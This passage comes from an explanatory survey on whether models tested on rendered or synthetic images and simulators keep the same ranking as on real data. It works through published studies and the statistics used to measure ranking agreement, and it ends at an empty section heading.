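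A second body of theory comes from statisticians who want to replace private records with synthetic ones. In *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018) considered a hospital that wants outsiders to compete to find the best algorithm for its data without seeing the data. They argued that the synthetic data need not resemble the original in every respect, as long as any two algorithms rank in the same order on both. They proposed scoring synthetic data by the share of algorithm pairs whose order it preserves. To show how this differs from realism, they randomly flipped some of the labels in a medical dataset. Wrong labels make every algorithm worse but need not change which one is best. Among 12 algorithms, the share of pairs that kept their order did not fall steadily as more labels were flipped, and at one step it rose.

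Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, study models trained on synthetic data and tested on real data. They prove that getting a comparison right requires less of the synthetic data than getting the scores right, which in turn requires less than matching the real distribution. Their simplest condition applies to two families of models. Suppose the best model in one family has an error of 10% on real data and the best in the other has 15%. If training on synthetic data raises the better family's error to 14%, it still has the lower error, because no training data can bring the other family below 15%.

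A rendered stress test lacks that protection because its models are already trained, and a render can raise the weaker model's score as easily as it can lower the stronger one's. The auditor therefore has to consider both gaps, whereas the theorem requires only one.

The same paper contains an example in which the comparison fails. Every synthetic label is correct, but the classes appear in the wrong proportions. One class makes up 80% of the real examples but only 20% of the synthetic ones. By the paper's formulas, a flexible family of classifiers trained on real data has an error of 20% on real examples, against 35% for a more restricted family. After training on synthetic data, their errors on real examples are 50% and 40%. The ranking reverses because the flexible family has more freedom to fit the wrong proportions.

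### How models come to have different gaps

Models can differ in how much computer graphics their training data contains. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, on 57 million images each. They trained one version only on natural images. For another, they replaced 13 million of these with "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures.

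The two versions were almost equally accurate on natural test images, at 36.9% and 37.3%. On renditions they scored 22.0% and 40.5%. The gap, meaning the score on renditions minus the score on natural images, was −14.9 points for the first version and +3.2 points for the second, so the differential gap was 18.1 points. A tester with only renditions would have reported that the second version led by 18.5 points, although its lead on natural images was only 0.4 points.

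The effect may be much weaker for high-quality renders. Mayilvahanan and colleagues classed these as natural images because their fine textures look like those in photographs, so their result applies most directly to stress tests with plain surfaces and simple shading. Still, it shows that training data alone can create a large differential gap between models of the same design, and auditors often don't know what a commercial model was trained on.

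Accuracy on the line had exceptions from the start. Miller and colleagues found no clear line on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new one. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relation, with the line explaining 44% of the variation when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 93% when it had the same statistical structure as the photographs. This matters for renders because they can also differ from photographs in fine grain, which people hardly notice.

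Later work found cases where the line slopes downwards, meaning that models that do better on familiar images do worse on unfamiliar ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated* (2022) reported this on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced it deliberately in more than 400 networks that classified satellite images. They gave the networks a shortcut by linking the region of the world to the correct label, and they corrupted the labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that had memorised all the wrong labels, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The relation stayed positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before full memorisation. Few real datasets have labels that bad, so the experiment shows only that a reversal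 is possible.

A more troubling finding for stress tests is that the usual relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images can reverse on some of the unfamiliar ones. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and searched the unfamiliar test images for subsets on which the relation fails. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation between the two accuracies, on a scale from −1 to +1, was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a selected 16% of the photographs. The selected photographs tended to be infrared or to show partly hidden animals, while the rest more often showed animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a selected 77% of the images.

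Some of this could be an artefact of the search, since the software looked for images that would make the correlation negative. But the researchers checked the subsets on models not used in the selection, and random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. The share of images in such subsets varied by dataset, and was only 6% in one made up of photographs, paintings and sketches. A stress test measures performance under narrow conditions, such as infrared light or a half-hidden object, so models that keep their order over a whole test set may not keep it in the condition the auditor asked about.

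Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that models' accuracies on original and shifted data often fall along a line partly because the benchmarks are poorly chosen. They derive conditions under which a change of data reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that a strong upward line should not appear when those conditions hold. Most popular benchmarks still produce such a line, which suggests that harmful shortcuts still work on their shifted data.

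The line can still be useful for stress tests designed to break shortcuts, as many are. When a tester moves a mug from a kitchen to a lawn, the matching photograph also lacks the kitchen, so the lost shortcut affects both scores. The argument against the line applies to cues that differ between a render and its photograph. For example, one model may recognise mugs by the fine texture of the glaze and another by their outline. If the renderer draws outlines well and glaze badly, the gap between rendered and real scores will differ for the two models.

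### Test data that favour one kind of model

A model can also score higher on synthetic test data because it resembles the program that generated them. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) found this in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, using records of prostate cancer patients. They trained a neural network to generate synthetic records, trained seven kinds of predictive model on its output, and scored the models on both synthetic and real records. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating the two classes.

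Logistic regression, a simple linear method, ranked first on real records with 0.869 but fourth on synthetic ones with 0.866. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.838 on real records and 0.885 on synthetic ones, where it ranked first. It was 0.031 behind logistic regression on real records and 0.019 ahead on synthetic ones, so the differential gap was 0.050. A deep neural network, the kind of model most like the generator, had the largest rise, from 0.767 to 0.849. The order reversed in 8 of the 21 pairs of models. Scores varied a good deal between the 20 runs, so the order of models with close averages is uncertain.

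van Breugel and colleagues explain that a complex model can learn the generator's mistakes along with the real patterns. Test data from the same generator contain the same mistakes, and so the model gets credit for them. When the researchers trained the generator several times from different random starting points and tested each model on output from the other copies, the true order returned.

This mechanism requires a model trained on the generator's output. A classifier trained only on photographs cannot have learned a graphics engine's quirks, but a robot controller or driving system trained in a simulator could have, so testing it in the same simulator may inflate its score. Testing in a second simulator can reveal the problem if the models' ranking changes. Agreement between the two simulators is weaker evidence, because both may simplify glass or skin in the same way. The bias does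 not always change the ranking. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023), image classifiers trained on generated images ranked similarly on generated and real test images.

### How much weaker the assumption is

An absolute claim requires a rendering gap that is small or known. A relative claim can be correct whatever the size of the gaps if they are nearly equal, so in that sense it needs a weaker assumption. But small gaps don't guarantee the correct order. If an auditor knows only that each model's gap is within 5 points, one gap could be +5 and the other −5, so a model that leads by 8 points on renders could still be worse on real images. The auditor therefore needs a bound on the differential gap, and only measurements on both renders and real images can show whether a proposed bound is realistic.

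## Do image models keep their ranking on real images?

Several research groups have scored the same models on real images and on either renders or images from a generative model. In most of their tests, the majority of model pairs kept the same order on real images. Many of the pairs that switched order had close scores on real images or had been trained on different kinds of data.

### Counting pairs with Kendall's tau

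A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1:

tau = (preserved pairs − reversed pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose four models score 80%, 76%, 70% and 55% on photographs, and 58%, 61%, 44% and 30% on renders. They form six pairs. The top two models switch places on renders and the other five pairs keep their order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0. If no models tie, the share of preserved pairs is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, which is 83% here. (A common version of the formula reduces the denominator when there are ties.)

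Tau weights every pair of models equally, regardless of the margin between them or their position in the ranking. In this example, an auditor who picks the top model on renders picks the wrong one for real images. If the bottom two models had switched places instead, tau would be the same, but the auditor would pick the right one.

### Ten algorithms for finding the same person

Person re-identification means finding the same person in images from different cameras. Given one image of a person, the algorithm sorts a large collection of other images by how likely they are to show that person. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top image is a correct match. Mean average precision also accounts for how high the other correct matches rank.

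*Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* (Kang, 2022) examined whether person re-identification algorithms rank the same on a rendered test set as on real ones. The rendered set, ClonedPerson, shows 3D characters in outfits copied from photographs of real people. The three real sets, CUHK03, Market-1501 and MSMT17, are widely used collections of pedestrian images. Kang trained ten algorithms on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others, using two more synthetic datasets, RandPerson and UnrealPerson, only for training.

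Scores on the renders were often very low. Algorithms trained on real images had a mean average precision between 0.7% and 9.2% on ClonedPerson, while the best of them reached 52.1% on Market-1501. Rendering may not be the only reason for the gap, since the test sets also differ in their scenes and in the number of images to search.

The algorithms ranked in mostly the same order on real images as on rendered ones. For Rank-1 accuracy, the mean tau was 0.866 between a real test set and the rendered one, or about 3 reversed pairs out of 45, and 0.870 between two real test sets. For mean average precision, the corresponding figures were 0.892 and 0.891.

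The comparison between real test sets is a valuable part of the study. Two sets of photographs don't rank algorithms identically either, so it would be unfair to expect a tau of 1 from renders. These are all 21 values for Rank-1 accuracy:

| Training set | Tau between two real test sets | Tau between a real and the rendered test set |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 (real) | 0.82 | 0.82, 0.91 |
| Market-1501 (real) | 0.76 | 0.87, 0.90 |
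| CUHK03 (real) | 0.96 | 0.69, 0.73 |
| RandPerson (synthetic) | 0.82, 0.82, 1.00 | 0.82, 1.00, 1.00 |
| UnrealPerson (synthetic) | 0.87, 0.87, 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.91 |

The averages are similar, but in one row, where the algorithms were trained on CUHK03, the renders matched the real-image ranking clearly less well than another real set did. Only one pair of algorithms changed order between the other two real sets, while seven pairs changed order between MSMT17 and the renders.

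Kang observes that most changes of order involve algorithms with similar scores, and five of these seven pairs were indeed within about 2 points of each other on MSMT17. In one of the other two pairs, the algorithm OSNet-IBN led AGW by nearly 12 points in Rank-1 accuracy on MSMT17 (27.9% to 16.1%), but AGW led on the renders (21.8% to 20.9%). OSNet-IBN led by only 1.4 points on Market-1501, so the size of the failure depends on which real images the auditor is interested in.

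### Testing for equivalence

Kang concludes that ClonedPerson is a reliable benchmark, "statistically the same as real-world datasets". Kang bases this on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two groups of numbers could come from the same distribution. The test compared the 9 values of tau between real sets with the 12 values between a real set and the renders. The test statistic is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two groups that lie below a threshold. For Rank-1 accuracy it was 0.17, and it would have had to exceed 0.60 to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

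With so few values, the test could miss a large difference, so failing to find one does not show that there is none. If half of the 12 values had been 0.3, far below every value for real sets, and the other half had followed the same distribution as the real ones, the statistic would have been 0.50. The renders would still have counted as equivalent to real images under Kang's rule.

In an equivalence test, the researcher decides beforehand how much lower the average tau may be, then checks whether the data rule out a larger shortfall. Kang's values meet this standard fairly well. If they were independent, a 95% interval for the difference between the two averages would extend about 0.08 either side of zero, which is roughly the change in tau from reversing the order of two pairs in 45.

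But the 21 comparisons are not independent. They all involve the same ten algorithms and draw on only 17 lists of scores, and all 12 values for renders depend on the same rendered test set. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger. The data support the narrower conclusion that ClonedPerson ranked these ten algorithms about as well, on average, as another real test set would have. They don't show how well another rendered test set would rank algorithms.

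### The training sets that changed places

The same tables contain another comparison that an auditor might want to make. Instead of fixing the training set and comparing algorithms, one can fix the algorithm and ask which training set produces the better model. These are the mean average precisions of TransMatcher, the best of the ten algorithms overall:

| TransMatcher trained on | Market-1501 (real) | CUHK03 (real) | ClonedPerson (rendered) |
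|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 (real) | 52.1% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| RandPerson (synthetic) | 48.8% | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| UnrealPerson (synthetic) | 59.5% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

The version trained on RandPerson scores more than twice as high on renders as the one trained on MSMT17, but lower on both real test sets. The MSMT17 version leads by 3.3 points on the real Market-1501 set and trails by 13.1 on renders, so the differential gap in the margin identity is −16.4 points.

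The better training set for TransMatcher and the other nine algorithms depends on whether the test images are rendered or real. All ten do better on ClonedPerson's renders after training on RandPerson than after training on MSMT17. On real images, training on MSMT17 gives better results for nine of the ten on Market-1501 and for all ten on CUHK03. A developer who tested only on ClonedPerson would have chosen the worse training set for real images in almost every case.

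The two synthetic training sets also change places. For all ten algorithms, UnrealPerson gives better results than RandPerson on Market-1501 but worse results on the ClonedPerson renders, so learning from synthetic images doesn't seem to be enough to explain the higher scores on ClonedPerson. RandPerson and ClonedPerson come from overlapping teams, so perhaps their characters or scenes have more in common. Van Breugel and colleagues found a similar advantage in medical records, where models trained on a generator's output scored too well on more output from the same generator.

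Kang notes that training on synthetic data greatly improves scores on ClonedPerson, and counts this in favour of using synthetic data for both training and testing. The scores on real images undermine that argument for RandPerson. They are more favourable for UnrealPerson, since six of the ten algorithms score higher on Market-1501 when trained on UnrealPerson than when trained on MSMT17.

The ten algorithms were all trained on the same images, with no rendered people among them, so much of the rendering gap is likely to cancel when they are compared. Less of it probably cancels between the two versions of TransMatcher, which share an architecture, because only one was trained on synthetic people. The commercial systems that auditors compare usually differ in both architecture and training data.

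### Vision-language models on rooftops and damaged cars

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Many auditors now have to compare models of this kind. The test used eleven scenes from solar installation and vehicle repair, built in the 3D renderer Blender. The renders imitate phone photographs, including missed focus, hand shake, sensor noise and compression.

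For three of the questions they also had real photographs, on which they ran 22 of the models:

- **Reading a tape measure.** One of the researchers photographed a tape held against everyday objects such as tables and monitors, giving 133 readings from 84 photographs. In the renders, the tape measures the height of a solar panel above a roof.
- **Naming the side of a car in view.** They used 117 real images of damaged vehicles.
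- **Rating how severe the damage is.** They used 63 photographs, which one of the researchers had rated.

The three Spearman correlations between the rankings on renders and photographs ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, with damage severity the lowest. Spearman's correlation is based on how far each model moves between the two rankings. Like tau, it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, but it is usually higher for the same amount of agreement. On both renders and photographs, models did worst at reading the tape and best at naming the side of the car.

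Perrault and colleagues conclude that the rankings transfer, and report that their correlations of 0.63 and 0.79 would be very unlikely if the two rankings were unrelated. But rankings can pass that test and still disagree on many pairs of models. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, these correlations correspond to a tau of about 0.45 and 0.6, so around 72% and 80% of pairs keep their order. If the photographs give the true order, an auditor who used the renders to choose between two random models from this panel would be wrong about once in every four or five choices.

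Some of those reversals must be due to chance, because with 63 photographs a model's accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points, and many pairs of models are too close to separate. The photographs also differ from the renders in content, which adds disagreement unrelated to rendering. Kang had a second set of photographs to compare with the first. Without one here, it's hard to say whether 0.63 is disappointing or about as good as possible.

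### Two drone tests with opposite results

Zhi and colleagues compared model rankings on synthetic and real images in two cases, and the ranking held in only one. Their synthetic images came from generative models, which produce an image from an instruction or another image without building a 3D scene, so the results are only indirect evidence about renderers. But the study sorts pairs of models more carefully than the others do, and its method works equally well for renders.

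The researchers compute a 95% interval for each margin, which is the difference between two models' scores. They draw images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then recompute the margin. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If the intervals for real and synthetic images both exclude zero, the pair is *preserved* when the same model scores higher on both kinds of image and *reversed* when a different model scores higher on each. If either interval includes zero, the pair is *unresolved*.

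In the first case, four systems looked for debris on roads. The researchers had 76 real images from drone videos and made 200 synthetic ones by having an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, add debris to real frames. Software and then a person rejected unconvincing results, and annotators drew boxes around the debris by hand. The score, F1, penalises both missed objects and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed objects)

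| System | F1 on real images | F1 on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

All four scores fell and the order stayed the same, so tau is 1. A more cautious count based on the intervals has three of the six pairs preserved (Gemini against each of the others), none reversed and three unresolved. Gemini came first in all 10,000 redraws on both kinds of image. When the researchers cut the synthetic set down to 76 images at random, Gemini always came first, but all four systems kept their order in only 71% of the samples.

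The systems ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images, although they made different mistakes on the synthetic ones. Rex-Omni raised 1.9 false alarms per real image and 10.2 per synthetic image, but correctly detected about as much debris per image in both sets. Gemini's false alarms rose less, from 0.3 to 1.2 per image.

In the second case, four detectors looked for eight classes of road user, such as cars and pedestrians. The real images were 1,610 photographs from VisDrone, a standard drone dataset. The 446 synthetic images came from a company's own generator and showed scenes such as illegal parking, street vending and water rescue. The score is average precision on a scale from 0 to 100:

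| Detector | Real images | Synthetic images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | +5.92 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | +19.99 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | +12.38 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | +12.98 |

Faster R-CNN went from first to last. It takes part in three of the six pairs, and all three changed direction, while the other three detectors kept their order. Tau is therefore 0. For Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR, the margin identity gives:

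−12.75 (synthetic margin) = +1.32 (real margin) − 14.07 (differential gap)

The differential gap of 14 points is much larger than the real lead of little more than 1, so the detectors can't keep their correct order. The researchers computed no intervals here, so these reversals don meet their definition of a reversed pair. Faster R-CNN's real lead over the other detectors was between 1.3 and 2.2 points. If the intervals for these margins included zero, the pairs would count as unresolved.

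The differential gaps don't clearly show that the first set of synthetic images was better than the second. In the debris test, Gemini's lead over Rex-Omni grew from 27.5 points to 40.5, a differential gap of 13 points. That is close to the 14 points that pushed Faster R-CNN below RF-DETR, though the two scores are on different scales. The gap in the debris test didn't harm the ranking because it favoured Gemini, which was already ahead. Gemini would have stayed first even with a 14-point differential gap against it, because it led its nearest rival by 20 points on real images.

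Object size may partly explain why the detectors' gaps differ. Zhi and colleagues found far fewer small objects in the company's synthetic images than in real images of the same kinds of scene. In the water-rescue scenes, only 0.35% of synthetic boxes were as small as the smallest quarter of real ones. Larger objects may help some detectors more than others. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they warn that the two cases differ in task, models and generator.

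### Twelve sets of synthetic faces

Testing the same models on different synthetic images shows more clearly how much the images matter. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran the same 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic and 7 real datasets. The models had to decide whether two images showed the same person. Most of the synthetic faces came from generative models alone, but two of the datasets also used 3D face models to guide the generator.

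The average Spearman correlation with the real rankings ranged from −0.52 for the ControlFace10k dataset to 0.87 for MorphFace and Vec2Face. ControlFace10k is one of the few datasets designed for testing, and its ranking tended to run opposite to the real one. The researchers attribute this to faces that are supposed to show different people but look too much alike.

A synthetic dataset's similarity to real data did not guarantee a good ranking of the models. The researchers measured the distance between synthetic and real datasets with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common statistic that compares image features extracted by a neural network. Datasets very far from real faces produced poor rankings, but CemiFace, which was closer to real faces than either of the two best datasets, had an average correlation of only 0.65.

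Results again differed among the real datasets, especially under the strictest measure, the share of genuine pairs a system rejects when it must accept no false ones. On that measure, each real dataset's average correlation with the other real ones was between 0.58 and 0.78. The synthetic dataset MorphFace had an average correlation of 0.79 with the real ones. So for some measures, a synthetic dataset can correlate with real datasets about as well as real datasets correlate with each other.

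Agreement can also vary between tasks within one benchmark. *SPBench* (2026) compares methods for processing seismic recordings, trained separately on synthetic and field data. Tau between the synthetic and field rankings was 0.73 for removing random noise but only 0.24 for separating overlapping signals. These recordings are not photographs, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a good tau on one task will hold for another.

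### How the choice of models affects agreement

Tau depends on which models the researchers include, even if the renders stay the same. Suppose four strong models have similar scores, and three of their six pairs have the same order on renders and photographs while the other three are reversed. Tau is 0, no better than chance. Adding a very weak model that comes last on both renders and photographs creates four new pairs, all with the same order on both, and tau rises to (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Adding an even weaker model raises it to (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.6, although the renders still don't help in choosing among the four strong models.

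Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *GraphUniverse* when they compared model rankings on synthetic and real networks of connected points, such as molecules. They left two simple baseline models out of their main comparison because both consistently did badly and would "artificially inflate" the correlations.

Kang's results show how large the effect can be. Kang divides the ten algorithms into a top group of three, a middle group of three and a bottom group of four. Of the 45 pairs, 33 consist of algorithms from different groups and 12 of algorithms from the same group. After training on CUHK03, the renders and MSMT17 agreed on all 33 pairs from different groups, but they disagreed on 7 of the 12 from the same group. Tau splits accordingly:

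33/45 + (5 − 7)/45 = 0.73 − 0.04 = 0.69

All of the agreement comes from pairs of algorithms in different groups. Within groups, the rankings on the renders matched those on real images slightly less often than chance. Only 1 of those 12 within-group pairs ranked differently on Market-1501 and MSMT17, so the algorithms were not too similar to rank. This comparison was the renders' worst in Kang's study. When the algorithms were trained on MSMT17, 4 of the 12 pairs reversed between Market-1501 and the renders, and the two algorithms in each of those pairs scored within 0.7 points of each other on Market-1501.

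The same split appears in research on scoring image captions. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) separates tau into the part that comes from spotting the worst captions and the part that comes from ranking the rest. On one widely used test set, the first part made up about 70% of the best metric's tau.

Correlations between scores can be even more misleading than correlations between ranks. One measure in the face recognition study was the error rate at the point where false matches and false rejections are equally common. For the synthetic dataset SynMulti-PIE, the linear correlation with real error rates averaged 0.85, but Spearman's rank correlation averaged −0.10. Probably, a few models with very high error rates on both kinds of image raised the linear correlation, while the rest were in no consistent order.

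When two models are very similar, chance alone can reverse their order. With a perfect renderer, a model would have the same true accuracy on renders as on photographs. If two models with true accuracies of 80% and 79% were tested on 500 of each, and their errors were independent, the better model would come out behind about 35% of the time on each set, so the two sets would disagree about 45% of the time. With 5,000 images in each set, they would still disagree about 19% of the time. If the models were 10 points apart, a disagreement would be very unlikely even with 500 images per set. In practice, models often fail on the same images, which makes these chance reversals rarer.

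Good renders can therefore look bad if the models tested are nearly equal, and bad renders can look good if a few of the models are weak. The detectors in the second drone test were within 2.2 points of each other on real images, while the debris systems were spread over 27.5 points. This difference in spread probably explains some of the contrast between a tau of 0 and a tau of 1.

Differences in training could also lower the agreement. Seven of the 24 face recognition models were trained only on synthetic faces, some of them on faces from the same generators that produced the test sets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that correlations for accuracy should exceed 0.9 before anyone relies on a synthetic face dataset, but they add that the right threshold depends on the number and choice of models.

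Zhi and colleagues' categories account for near-equal models by counting pairs that the data cannot separate as unresolved. They don't account for weak models, which add many easy pairs that are both resolved and preserved, and so raise the overall tau. A researcher can address this by reporting pairs separately according to their margin on real images, for instance under 2 points, 2 to 10 points and over 10. An auditor choosing between two strong candidates can then check how often the renders gave the correct order for similarly close pairs.

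## Do robot policies keep their ranking on real robots?

A robot policy is a program that receives camera images and chooses the robot's next movement. Robotics researchers often run the same policies on simulated and real robots and count how often each one succeeds, so many rankings on renders can be compared directly with rankings in reality. Most of these rankings agree when the simulation closely copies the real room, camera and robot. Otherwise, the results range from excellent agreement to a complete reversal.

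These comparisons are only indirect evidence about rendering, because a simulator must also model how the motors respond and whether a cup slips. The gap between a policy's simulated and real scores therefore combines errors in the images with errors in physics and control. Two policies may swap places because the simulated friction is wrong, or keep their order because errors of both kinds cancelled out. Mistakes also build up, since each movement determines the next camera image.

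### Two measures of agreement

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated scores *s* and the real scores *r* of several policies:

coefficient = Σ(*s* − mean *s*)(*r* − mean *r*) ÷ √(Σ(*s* − mean *s*)² × Σ(*r* − mean *r*)²)

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation.

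Simulated scores can correlate highly with real scores and still put some policies in the wrong order, so Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proposed a second measure, mean maximum rank violation, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores; otherwise it is zero. The measure averages each policy's largest violation, so lower is better.

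Here are three invented policies in two invented simulators:

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Policy B | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Policy C | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Correlation with real scores | | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | | 0.067 | 0 |

The real scores of A, B and C differ from their average of 60 by +20, +10 and −30. Their scores in simulator 1 differ from their average of 50 by +10, +15 and −25. The products of these differences add up to 200 + 150 + 750 = 1,100. The squares add up to 1,400 for the real scores and 950 for the simulated ones, so the correlation is 1,100 ÷ √(1,400 × 950) = 0.95. But B scores higher than A in simulator 1, while A's real score is 10 points higher than B's. A and B therefore each have a largest ranking violation of 0.10 and C has none, so the average is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.067.

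Simulator 2 ranks all three policies correctly, but its correlation is only 0.70 because it scores policy B far too low. A developer who chose a simulator by its correlation would choose simulator 1, which ranks the wrong policy first. Policy C raises simulator 1's correlation because it does badly everywhere, much as very weak models raise Kendall's tau.

Rank violation also has a weakness, because it can't exceed the spread of the real scores. If all the policies score within 5 points of each other on the real robot, the measure stays at or below 0.05 even when the simulator reverses the whole order.

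A real case resembles simulator 1. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) tested five versions of a policy that drives a robot to the place shown in a photograph. The success rates give a correlation of 0.82 between simulation and reality, but also a large rank violation of 0.22. The three best versions in simulation scored 61.0%, 60.3% and 60.0% there, and 60%, 50% and 90% on the real robot. The third was therefore the best on the real robot by 30 points, but each version had only ten real trials, so that gap is the difference between nine successes and six.

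### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models on driving a robot to a given point in a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room in three layouts, loaded the scans into the simulator Habitat, and ran each model 45 times in simulation and 45 times in the room.

The first simulation tests used essentially the settings of a 2019 competition held in the simulator. The correlation between success rates in simulation and on the real robot was 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success on the real robot varied widely. On a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the real robot.

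One reason was the way the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real one stopped. Models trained with sliding learned to use it to take shortcuts. One of them had a route score of 0.80 in the simulator with sliding, 0.44 in the simulator without it, and 0.58 in the real room.

The researchers then tried every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements, and kept the one with the highest correlation, which had no sliding and no noise. This change in physics alone raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the number of reversed pairs from 9 to 5. Scan quality also mattered, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the 3D model lowered the correlation by 23%.

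The tuned figures probably overstate how well the simulator matches real robots, because the researchers chose the settings and measured the correlation on the same nine models. Real robots' movements are noisy, so the choice of zero noise suggests that the noise model was wrong, as the researchers note.

### A reversal among systems trained in simulation

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three systems for finding objects, such as a couch, with a robot in six unfamiliar homes. The classical system builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area. The modular system builds the same map, but a trained network decides where to look next. The end-to-end system is a single network that turns images directly into movements.

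| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The classical system beat the end-to-end one both in simulation and in real homes, so this result is not a reversal, though people sometimes describe it as one. The two were nearly tied in simulation, where the classical system led by 1 point, but in real homes it led by 57.

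In the paper's detailed results, the 77% is the score of one version of the end-to-end system, but the version that the researchers chose for the six homes scored 48% on the same simulated benchmark. By that figure, the simulator did rank the end-to-end system clearly last.

The reversal is among the four versions of the end-to-end system, which the researchers compared in one home before choosing:

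| Version | Simulated benchmark | Real home (ten trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 30% |

Five of the six pairs of versions reverse their order on the real robot, and the sixth pair ties there. The correlation between simulated and real scores is −0.97. Version 1 was trained with the benchmark's camera settings and used an object-recognition network trained on simulated images. Version 4 was trained with the real robot's camera settings, used a recognition network trained on real images, and skipped a final stage of trial-and-error training in the simulator. Every change that suited the policy to the simulator raised its simulated score and either lowered its real score or left it at zero. The best and worst versions differ by only three successes on the real robot, with ten trials each, so the exact order is uncertain.

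The images probably explain much of the problem here. When Gervet and colleagues tested a recognition network trained on simulated images, its detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 on simulated images to 0.10 on real ones. The score of a network trained on real images fell from 0.50 on real images to 0.35 on simulated ones. The modular system's exploration network is less exposed to this problem because its input is a map rather than pixels.

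(Gervet and colleagues use the name of the correlation coefficient for a different quantity, namely how well one policy's successes and failures in simulation match its own in reality, trial by trial. Their figure of 0.70 for the modular system is not about rankings.)

### A general benchmark and a copy of the real setup

In their main experiment, Silwal and colleagues tested five pretrained image networks, which turn camera images into features that a policy can use. They trained policies on top of each network for four tasks: pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. They then compared success on real robots with two sets of simulated results. One came from CortexBench, a general benchmark with similar but mostly not identical tasks. The other came from simulations they built to mirror their own robots, objects and cameras, with the same number of training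 demonstrations as in reality.

The correlation with real results was −0.475 for CortexBench and 0.895 for the mirrored simulations. This is strong evidence that a good score on a general benchmark may be a poor predictor of performance on a particular real setup. But neither figure measures how well simulation ranks the five networks, because each point in the calculation is one network on one task. Reaching a position was easy and pushing a cube was hard in both the mirrored simulations and reality, which raises the correlation regardless of how the networks rank. Within single tasks, the correlations calculated from the paper's success rates are between 0.66 and 0.79. The negative figure for CortexBench also depends partly on which of its tasks were hard.

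For these four tasks, the researchers also used different policies in simulation and on the real robot, training one set on simulated demonstrations and the other on real ones. When they ran the simulation-trained policies on the real arm, success at reaching a position fell from at least 80% to zero for all five networks. The result therefore helps someone choosing an image network, but it would not reassure an auditor examining one finished policy.

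### Eight successes against seven

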